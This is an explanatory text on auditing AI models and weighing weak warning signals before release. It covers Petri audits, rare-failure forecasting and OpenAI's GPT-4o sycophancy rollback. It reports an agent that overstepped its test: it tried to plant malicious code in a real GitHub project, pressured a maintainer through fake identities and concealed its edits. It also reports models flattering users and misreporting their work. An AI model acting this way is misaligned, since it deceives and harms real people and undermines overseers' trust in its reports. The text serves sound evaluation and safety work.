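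What auditors can find depends partly on their access. With only a chat window, they can ask questions and read the replies, but with the training data, they can also search for the examples that taught the model its odd behaviour. If they have the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, they can examine its internal calculations too. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that most commercial AI systems don't provide full access to the model, so outside red-teamers mostly have to rely on observing its behaviour.

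### Automated audits with Petri

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool that uses one AI model to test another. Based on Anthropic's description, the process would have three stages if the shop used it.

1. A person writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation to explore. It might say, "Pose as a customer whose father has just died, and see whether the chatbot offers money against the shop's policy."
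2. An *auditor* model plays the customer. It also writes the chatbot's standing instructions, invents tools such as an order database, and makes up the results when the chatbot uses them. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try a different message.
3. A *judge* model reads the transcripts and scores each one from 0 to 1 on several scales. Staff can then start with the most interesting transcripts.

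Petri is more open-ended than an ordinary evaluation because its auditor can follow up on a hint of trouble for many turns, whereas a fixed test question gets one reply. Somebody still has to write the seed instructions, however.

For the first release, in October 2025, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seeds. The audits produced examples of deception, attempts to undermine oversight, whistleblowing and cooperation with misuse. Like Gray Swan's figures, these results don't measure how often the behaviours occur in ordinary use.

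Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, as well as measures to make the audits more realistic, because models may notice they are being tested. Petri is now a collaboration between Meridian Labs and the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in seeds. According to IT Brief Australia, Anthropic has also linked Petri with Bloom, a tool that examines a specific behaviour in more depth. A team could use Petri to find the refund problem and Bloom to study it.

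The Petri judge might mark a refund as improper when the auditor's invented policy allowed it, or accept a bad action because the model gave a plausible reason for it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describe a problem like the second one with a monitor at Anthropic. In an earlier incident involving Anthropic's model Mythos 5, the monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning would have justified it.

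Staff who read only the high-scoring transcripts will catch the judge's false alarms but none of its misses, so they also need to read a random sample of the transcripts that the judge rated harmless.

### Evaluations built from real traffic

Developers can also take scenarios from their users. OpenAI says many of its traditional evaluations already come from production traffic. Williams and colleagues tested OpenAI's newer method, the simulated release, by comparing its forecasts with real traffic.

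The Decoder reports that the study covered four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they could see any data from its release, so they could not adjust the method, even unconsciously, to fit the results.

Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with two simpler forecasts for behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation came closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11 cases, and closer than an estimate from difficult prompts did in all 4 cases. These results favour the simulation, but the number of comparisons is small. If each were an independent coin toss, the simulation would come closer in at least 8 of 11 about 11% of the time, and in 4 of 4 about 6%.

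Real conversations also contain clues that a test writer would not have provided. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) has a reasoning model study how users respond to a reply to work out whether the model that wrote it did something wrong, and why. If a customer writes "I asked for a size 8, and you cancelled my order", the complaint shows what went wrong even if nobody had listed that kind of failure. Like user ratings, the method probably has trouble detecting failures that please people.

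Outside researchers rarely have access to private traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public collections of conversations could replace it. Outside groups in Anthropic's pilot had trouble when they moved from WildChat to Claude's traffic, which is a reason for caution about this.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

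For failures too rare to appear in a replay, a team can use the forecasting method by Jones and colleagues. It starts from each query's *elicitation probability*, *p*, the share of replies to that query that show the behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one of 1,000 replies to the same question, *p* is about 0.001, and a tester who asked once would probably see nothing wrong.

Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. *Q*(1,000) is then roughly the risk of the worst query in a set of 1,000. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score,

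*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests a simple pattern among the highest scores. If *ψ*(*n*) is the score that corresponds to *Q*(*n*), then

ln(1/*n*) ≈ *aψ*(*n*) + *b*

The researchers find *a*, which is negative, and *b* by fitting a straight line to the ten riskiest test queries. Solving for the score and converting it back to a probability gives

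*ψ*(*n*) ≈ −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

*Q*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−*ψ*(*n*)))

(The paper prints the first of these with −*b*, which appears to be a mistake.) Under the formula, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *p* by the same factor.

For example, suppose a team tests 1,000 queries. One query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, or 10⁻³. The tenfold step has reduced the exponent from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Another tenfold step reduces it to 2.25, and a further one to about 1.69. The forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is therefore 10^−1.69, or about 2%. The riskiest query in the test produced the failure once in 1,000 replies, but the riskiest one in this larger set would produce it about once in 50. (A real forecast would use ten queries to fit the line, and this example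 uses only two points.)

Many small risks can also add up. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. In general, the chance is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They compared their method with a simpler one that assumes the scores of all the queries follow a bell curve. They report average errors on a logarithmic scale, which the table converts into factors.

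| Quantity forecast | Typical error of their method | Typical error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen risk level | 6-fold to 7-fold | 2,000-fold to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 20-fold | 300-fold |

A minority of very bad forecasts raises the average error to 50-fold. Across all the settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

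Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one particular dangerous sentence, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts of the worst query's risk were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, and in three-quarters of cases they correctly predicted whether that risk would exceed 50%.

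The method can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues used it to choose between a few queries from an expensive model and many from a cheap one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. The forecasts' accuracy was 79% when the two options differed by a factor of more than 100.

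None of the experiments forecast more than a thousandfold increase in queries, so nobody has checked the method against billions of real queries. Queries also change as attackers learn what works and users find new purposes for a model. Jones and colleagues suggest running the forecasts continuously on live traffic to make them less sensitive to such changes.

### AISI's tests with live internet access

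An agent's behaviour also depends on the people and computers it can reach, as AISI learned in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet because a human attacker would have it. AISI also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities.

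In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to its model Mythos 5. The other run involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
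| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

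A closed simulation would have contained no real maintainer to deceive, and an evaluation that measured only whether the agent found the protected data would not have recorded the deception. The runs could also affect one another because they took place on the live internet. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

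This makes the rates hard to interpret. Mythos 5 acted beyond its remit in 21% of its runs, but some runs influenced others, and most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity. The 44 clean runs from the other five models are weak evidence too. Even if those models were equally risky and every run was independent, the results would be compatible with a rate of nearly 7%.

The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its security software flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI acknowledges that this was general security monitoring, and that a monitor built to watch the evaluation live could have caught the behaviour sooner.

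AISI's choices contributed to the incident. Some runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet connection. These mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also exceeded their remit in some runs where they had the necessary instructions. But the test conditions differed from those of any public product, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

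AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI has since tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during runs and changed how it designs evaluations. It resumed most of its testing around the beginning of October.

### Turning the July incident into an evaluation

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI then turned the incident into tests that could be repeated safely. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their records with a summary of their work so far. The researchers took such a summary from the moment Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue. AISI's internal version of Petri simulated the results of the model's actions, and nothing reached the real internet.

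The edits added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The researchers also asked the model directly about the situation. With about four or more edits, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models tested this way frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm, so a red team that only interviewed them could have missed the failure.

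Access to the models' full chain of thought helped the researchers see how this happened. Between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm. Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated and gave bad reasons. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too.

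In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI's replays began later, when the attack was already under way, so they measured whether a model would continue it. A model that rarely starts an attack may still continue one it finds in its own notes.

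Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 varied scenarios to find out whether the problem extended beyond this one incident. Each scenario gives a model a cybersecurity challenge and tests whether it attacks people or organisations unrelated to the task. They tested eight recent models and found that others besides Mythos 5 made the same kind of attack. AISI can now run these scenarios on future models without putting a real maintainer at risk.

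But the safer test lacks some of the realism that exposed the failure. The researchers excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the replays because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, but its reasoning showed more awareness that someone might be testing its alignment, which may partly explain its good behaviour.

Awareness also makes bad behaviour harder to interpret. A model may attack its targets in these scenarios because it thinks, correctly, that they are simulated. But in July, Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat such attacks as important evidence of a failure even when the model says it is in a simulation.

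## How much weight should a weak signal get?

AISI's researchers had transcripts of an attack, but safety teams usually have much less evidence. A *weak signal* is an observation that fits a real problem but is also common when nothing is wrong. If an employee at the shop says the new chatbot seems a bit too eager to please, that may be the first sign of the refund problem, or the employee may just prefer a cooler tone. OpenAI had to weigh a similar remark in April 2025 before releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

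### How the update passed review

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, staff often test many small training changes separately, then combine them and evaluate the result.

One of OpenAI's April changes added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the model's reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and replies like the highly rated ones become more likely. Other changes concerned memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice.

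The combined model then went through four kinds of review.

| Review | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Experts' impressions after long conversations with the model | Some testers said that it "felt" slightly off |
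| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

No review before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

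Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report a more specific warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The update, which staff called HH, won the A/B tests, and users were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH prolonged conversations and praised the user too much. Three employees said this team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but it matters whether managers heard that the model felt off or, more specifically, that it flattered people.

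OpenAI launched because users in the A/B test had responded well. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists who authorised the release among the questions still open.

### From rollout to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. In a more worrying case cited by Georgetown Law, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised the user for speaking the truth.

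Staff monitored the update over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

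The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version to preserve gains in maths, science and coding.

Another warning had come earlier, in March, when Altman and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not yet for psychological distress.

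### Has OpenAI blocked a launch since?

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give spot checks more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone independent to verify its fixes.

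In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October, because of its behaviour. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. She described it as less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and said it pressed on with tasks without asking permission. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) mentions concerns voiced by the company's researchers.

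This decision fulfils part of the promise, since OpenAI gave up a more capable product because of how it behaved. But in April 2025 the testers' impressions conflicted with the measurements, whereas in September 2026 the researchers had bad test results to support them. It is harder to block a launch on unease alone when the scores look good, and the GPT-6.1 case doesn't show that OpenAI would do so.

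OpenAI has since made its reviews more formal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release, and that the new requirements slow releases down. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI evidently considered that fault tolerable, so a decline in honesty doesn't automatically block a release.

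### Sensitivity and threshold

Engineers and psychologists developed *signal detection theory* in the 1950s, partly from work on radar. It separates how good testers are from how uneasy they should be before they speak up and how seriously managers should take them. *Sensitivity* is how well an observer can tell a real problem from a false one. The *threshold*, like a classifier's, is the point at which the observer reacts.

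Suppose testers score each update for oddness. Sound updates average 0 and updates with a serious fault average 1.68. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the curves overlap. The usual measure of sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

*d*′ = (1.68 − 0)/1 = 1.68

Suppose the testers see 1,000 updates, 50 of which have a serious fault. All these numbers are invented to show how the threshold works.

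| Testers object when the score exceeds | Faulty updates caught | Faulty updates missed | False alarms | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 2 | 475 | 9% |
| 0.84 | 40 | 10 | 190 | 17% |
| 1.68 | 25 | 25 | 44 | 36% |

A manager who is tired of false alarms might tell the testers to object only when they are sure. That would move them down the table without improving their judgement. False alarms would fall from 190 to 44, but the testers would miss 15 more serious faults.

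To reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, the team has to raise its sensitivity, perhaps by giving testers more time or a more specific question. If *d*′ rose to 2.5 and the threshold stayed at 0.84, the team would catch 48 of the 50 faulty updates and still have 190 false alarms.

### What the testers' unease was worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a signal should change the estimated odds of a fault. The odds after the signal equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more often the signal appears when the fault exists than when it doesn't.

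Take the middle row of the table as an illustration of the GPT-4o decision. Before anyone tries the update, the chance of a serious fault is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Testers object to 80% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones, so their unease is four times likelier if the fault exists. The new odds are

(1/19) × 4 = 4/19

which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%. The fault is still unlikely, but more than three times as likely as before.

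Then the A/B test comes back, and users like the update. If they would like it equally often with or without the fault, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 17%. Suppose, however, that the managers treat the result as five-to-one evidence of safety. They divide the odds by five:

(4/19)/5 = 4/95

The probability falls to 4/99, or about 4%. This is lower than the 5% they started with, so a test that could not detect the fault has lowered the probability by more than the testers' warning raised it.

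For sycophancy, a likelihood ratio of 1 may even be too low, because the fault could have improved the A/B test result. OpenAI acknowledges that users' feedback can favour agreeable replies. It had also trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, then counted the same kind of clicks in the A/B test. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would tend to do well on both. If the good result was 1.5 times as likely with the fault as without it, the probability of the fault rises to 24%.

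The calculation depends just as much on the testers' record. If they object to half of all sound updates, their unease is only 1.6 times as likely when the fault exists as when it doesn't, and the probability of the fault is about 8%. OpenAI's account doesn't include that record. A developer could compile one by having its testers write down their concerns before each launch and checking later which concerns were right.

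### When a delay pays

A 17% chance of a fault could justify a delay for one product and not for another. Let *p* be the probability of the fault, *L* the loss that a delay would avoid if the fault exists, and *C* the cost of the delay. On average, delay pays when

*pL* > *C*

or when *L*/*C* is greater than 1/*p*. At 17%, the avoidable loss has to be more than about six times the cost of the delay. At 4%, it has to be about 25 times the cost. If a team thinks that the loss would be ten times the cost, its reading of the A/B test therefore decides whether it launches.

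The loss counts only if the delay would prevent it. If another week of testing had an even chance of revealing the fault, the required ratio would double to nearly 12. A quick rollback also limits how much harm a delay can prevent, although it can't undo the harm to someone who has already stopped taking medication. During a delay, OpenAI's users would have stayed on the March version, so they would have avoided only the flattery the update added, unless the extra testing had exposed the fault in both versions.

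Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show how severe the harm could be, but they are not limited to the five days of the April update, and a crisis during a conversation doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused it.

A large user base does not in itself favour delay. With 500 million users, a fault harms more people, but a delay also keeps a useful improvement from more people. If both totals grow in proportion, their ratio stays the same. Who bears the losses matters more. The company loses sales and momentum when it waits, while much of the harm from a bad launch falls on users, so managers who look mainly at the company's accounts will launch too readily.

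### The case for trusting the measurements

OpenAI's decision was less careless than it looks. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that developers check perhaps hundreds of signals before such a release, and many of them indicated that the new model was better. He writes that models often feel strange and that testers can talk themselves into believing a model is good or bad. In the middle row of the table, 190 of the 230 objections were false alarms. A company that delayed an update for every objection would repeatedly withhold improvements for no reason.

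Vague concerns are also hard to settle. Someone can check a tester's claim that a model gives wrong refund amounts, but if the tester says only that the model feels off, an engineer doesn't know what to change or how to tell when the problem is gone. Experts' tastes can differ from users' needs, too. Lambert raises the possibility that the April model was a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only in personal reflection and debate.

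Caution can also make the product worse. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Jain describes a similar trade-off for agents. A model that stays strictly within its permissions may give up at the first obstacle, which she calls laziness.

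These are good reasons not to give every uneasy tester a veto, but weaker reasons to launch immediately, because a team can often find out more without a long delay. Lambert himself thinks it is easy to mistake a large set of measurements for a complete one. OpenAI had many measurements of the April model, but none covered the trait that the model was supposed to avoid under the company's own written principles.

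### How anomalies become normal

A team's threshold can rise without anyone deciding to raise it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the January 1986 space shuttle disaster.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for any damage to them, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one. They analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and kept flying. After it happened again and the shuttle returned safely, they came to expect some erosion, and worse damage on later flights seemed only slightly beyond what they had already accepted. On the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the weather was too cold for the seals. They could not prove it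 with the data they had, and the managers went ahead with the launch, which killed all seven astronauts. Vaughan argues that the managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives, and that each decision followed from earlier ones made through normal procedures.

Some of this learning is reasonable, since an anomaly that keeps turning out to be harmless is probably less dangerous than it first appeared. But it is a mistake to learn too much from a short record. Ten harmless anomalies in a row are still compatible with a 26% chance of disaster each time, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

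This kind of drift happens easily with chatbots, because they often behave oddly and usually do no visible harm. OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April 2025, and the March version was already too flattering. Testers who compared HH with that version would have seen only the latest increase, which may partly explain why they called HH slightly off. A team can guard against this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version, and by writing down in advance how much total change it will accept.

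### Why the warning looks clearer now

Anyone who reads about the April testers already knows they were right. In experiments, people who know how an event turned out tend to overrate how predictable it was. Roberta Wohlstetter similarly argued in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) that American officials had received signs of a coming attack along with many others that pointed elsewhere, and that people could easily pick out the right ones only afterwards. Vaughan applies the same caution to Challenger, where the warnings looked mixed, weak or routine to the people who received them.

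The objection is persuasive in OpenAI's case, because a postmortem of a failed launch describes one correct warning and leaves out the updates that felt equally strange and turned out fine. In the invented example, a historian who studied only the 50 faulty updates would find that testers had objected to 40 of them and might conclude that managers should always listen, because the study would not include the 190 false alarms.

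But part of the decision looks wrong even without hindsight. Before the launch, OpenAI could have known that it had no release test for sycophancy, that its own principles prohibited sycophancy, and that the A/B test rewarded replies people liked. Those facts were reason enough to find out what the testers meant, even if they didn't justify cancelling the update.

### Making a faint signal stronger

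A targeted test is often the easiest next step. To check for flattery, a team could show both versions of a model the same mediocre essay, saying in some conversations that the user wrote it and in others that a stranger did. If the new version praises the user's work much more than the old one does, the team has measured a problem it had only suspected.

Suppose 90% of faulty updates and 10% of sound ones fail such a test. Starting from 17%, a failure raises the probability of a fault to 65%, and a pass lowers it to about 2%. A team that considers the avoidable loss ten times as large as the loss from delay should hold the update if it fails and launch it if it passes. OpenAI could have built on existing work. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to two public sets of test questions. But a set that checked only whether the model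 agreed with users' opinions might have missed that it encouraged their anger or impulsive plans.

Some tests take almost no effort. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" and asked colleagues to include those words, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The researcher's hunch was correct, but the increases did not look especially alarming, and the habit grew over the following months.

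By the delay rule, it was reasonable not to worry about a few goblins, but their cause mattered more than the goblins themselves. When staff investigated again after GPT-5.4, they found that the "Nerdy" personality, a style users could select, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies and 66.7% of its goblins. That is about 78 times as many goblins per reply as in the rest of the traffic. A reward meant to encourage the nerdy style had favoured creature words, and the habit had spread to replies outside that style. GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found this, and it picked up the habit too. If the first check had also broken the count down by personality, it might have exposed the faulty reward several months earlier.

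A second observer can help if the two people form their opinions separately. In the illustration, the probability rises from 17% to 46% if another tester with the same record also feels uneasy, and falls back to 5% if that tester notices nothing. But if the second tester has read the first one's complaint on Slack, their agreement raises the probability much less, because the complaint may have influenced the second tester's impression. The team can avoid this by giving the second tester replies from both versions without saying which is which.

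A smaller rollout reduces the harm while the team looks for evidence. Released to 1% of ChatGPT's users in April 2025, the update would have reached five million people a week instead of 500 million. But OpenAI had already tested it on a small number of users and had learned mainly that they liked it. To learn more from a limited release, someone has to look for problems that don't appear in click data. If excessive flattery appeared in one conversation in 100, a reviewer who read 480 random conversations in a day would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one example.

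## How do investigators get stuck on a wrong explanation?

A team's first explanation for a signal affects which evidence it looks at next. *Fixation* means keeping an explanation after the evidence weighs against it. Most research on fixation concerns people who treat patients or run dangerous equipment, but two Anthropic reports on faults in 2025 and 2026 describe similar difficulties among engineers who maintain an AI model.

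### What fixation looks like

*Behind Human Error*, a survey of research on accidents, distinguishes people who are fixated on an explanation from people who never had evidence against it. Fixated people usually start with an explanation that fits what they know at the time. They then stick to it for a while, and miss or explain away evidence that could have changed their minds.

In 1990, the researchers Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described three patterns of fixation. Suppose a shop is losing money on refunds and its manager wants to know why.

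- *"This and nothing else."* The manager is sure that customers are forging screenshots and keeps checking them, though the checks never turn up a forgery.
- *"Everything but that."* The manager blames the payment software, a dishonest employee and then hackers, but never the chatbot.
- *"Everything is O.K."* The manager decides that refunds always go up and down a bit.

Investigators are more likely to make these mistakes when the early clues strongly suggest a wrong answer and the later, weaker clues suggest the right one. If the shop dealt with real fraud last month, forgery is a sensible first guess.

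A reasonable belief can also lead people to rule out the true cause. *Behind Human Error* describes a heart operation in which doctors used a machine to control the flow of a drug that lowers blood pressure. A closed valve stopped the drug, and the machine sounded an alarm. When the doctors opened the valve, the drug poured into the patient. The machine could only count separate drops, so it detected no flow and repeated the alarm. The patient's blood pressure fell and the doctors switched the machine off, but the drug kept running. They didn't suspect the machine because it was off. Only when they were hanging another bag beside the drug did they see that the drug had almost run out.

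The patient suffered no lasting harm because the doctors had given the right drugs to raise the blood pressure, even though they didn't know why it was low. An AI team can similarly restore an earlier version of a system before understanding the fault.

### Fitting facts to a frame

Gary Klein, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman introduced the data/frame theory in 2006, according to *Data-Frame Theory* on Klein's website. It holds that people use a frame to decide which facts matter, and use the facts to choose and repair the frame. *FOCUS*, a 2007 report for the US Army by Sieck, Klein and colleagues, divides this work into six activities.

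| Activity | What the shop's manager might do |
|---|---|
| Elaborating the frame | Look for links between the supposed forgers |
| Questioning it | Notice that the screenshots match the shop's own records |
| Preserving it | Decide that the forgers must have altered the records too |
| Comparing frames | Ask what would be true if the chatbot were at fault but not if customers were lying |
| Seeking a frame | Drop the forgery theory and look for two or three firm facts to build on |
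| Re-framing | Conclude that the chatbot made the promises, and reread the complaints dismissed earlier |

Investigators are sometimes right to keep their explanation despite conflicting evidence, since real investigations contain false alarms and irrelevant oddities. The manager can't easily tell at the time whether dismissing a particular piece of evidence is good judgement or fixation.

An investigator can also word a question so that it suggests an explanation. In November 2026 the head of a dating company asked a Google model to check whether Claude had sabotaged his code, and the model reported sabotage, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026). Anthropic disputes the accusation.

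Sieck and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment in which the psychologist Kevin Dunbar had participants try to discover how some genes control others. Participants began with the same wrong hypothesis as the biologists who had originally solved the problem, and then their simulated experiments gave results that didn't fit it. None of those who kept looking for support for the hypothesis found the answer, while those who set out to explain the odd results tended to find it.

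Experience seems to help people ask such questions. Sieck and colleagues gave about 60 people an account of a bus service for Serb students in Kosovo, which lost most of its passengers after US forces withdrew its armoured escort. Of the people with field experience, 23% asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with 4% of trained novices and 10% of laypeople. But experienced people tended to be more confident when the evidence was unclear. The researchers describe the evidence that experts fixate less as "quite mixed".

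### Doctors who changed their minds too often

Jenny Rudolph's dissertation on trainee anaesthetists, *Into the big muddy and out again* (2003), suggests that considering more explanations, the obvious cure for fixation, can also fail. She calls the opposite error "diagnostic vagabonding", where someone jumps between diagnoses without testing or treating any of them thoroughly.

Rudolph put 39 advanced trainee doctors, one at a time, in a realistic operating theatre with a computer-controlled mannequin. It represented a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix out. Her oxygen level began to fall because mucus had partly blocked her breathing tube. Asthma, a collapsed lung and too little muscle relaxant were all plausible causes, but the doctors could find evidence against each, and treating them brought no lasting improvement. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and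 Carroll, 2008) reports the results as averages for four groups.

| Group | Doctors | Solved the problem | Diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favourite | Different treatment steps per diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Vagabonds | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

The vagabonds considered the most diagnoses, but none of these doctors solved the problem. The fixated doctors considered nearly four but kept returning to one. The successful doctors stood out for how far they pursued each idea, through several steps of treatment and testing that could show a diagnosis was wrong. Rudolph defined the groups by how the doctors behaved, so some of the differences between the rows result from those definitions. The study also used only one medical problem.

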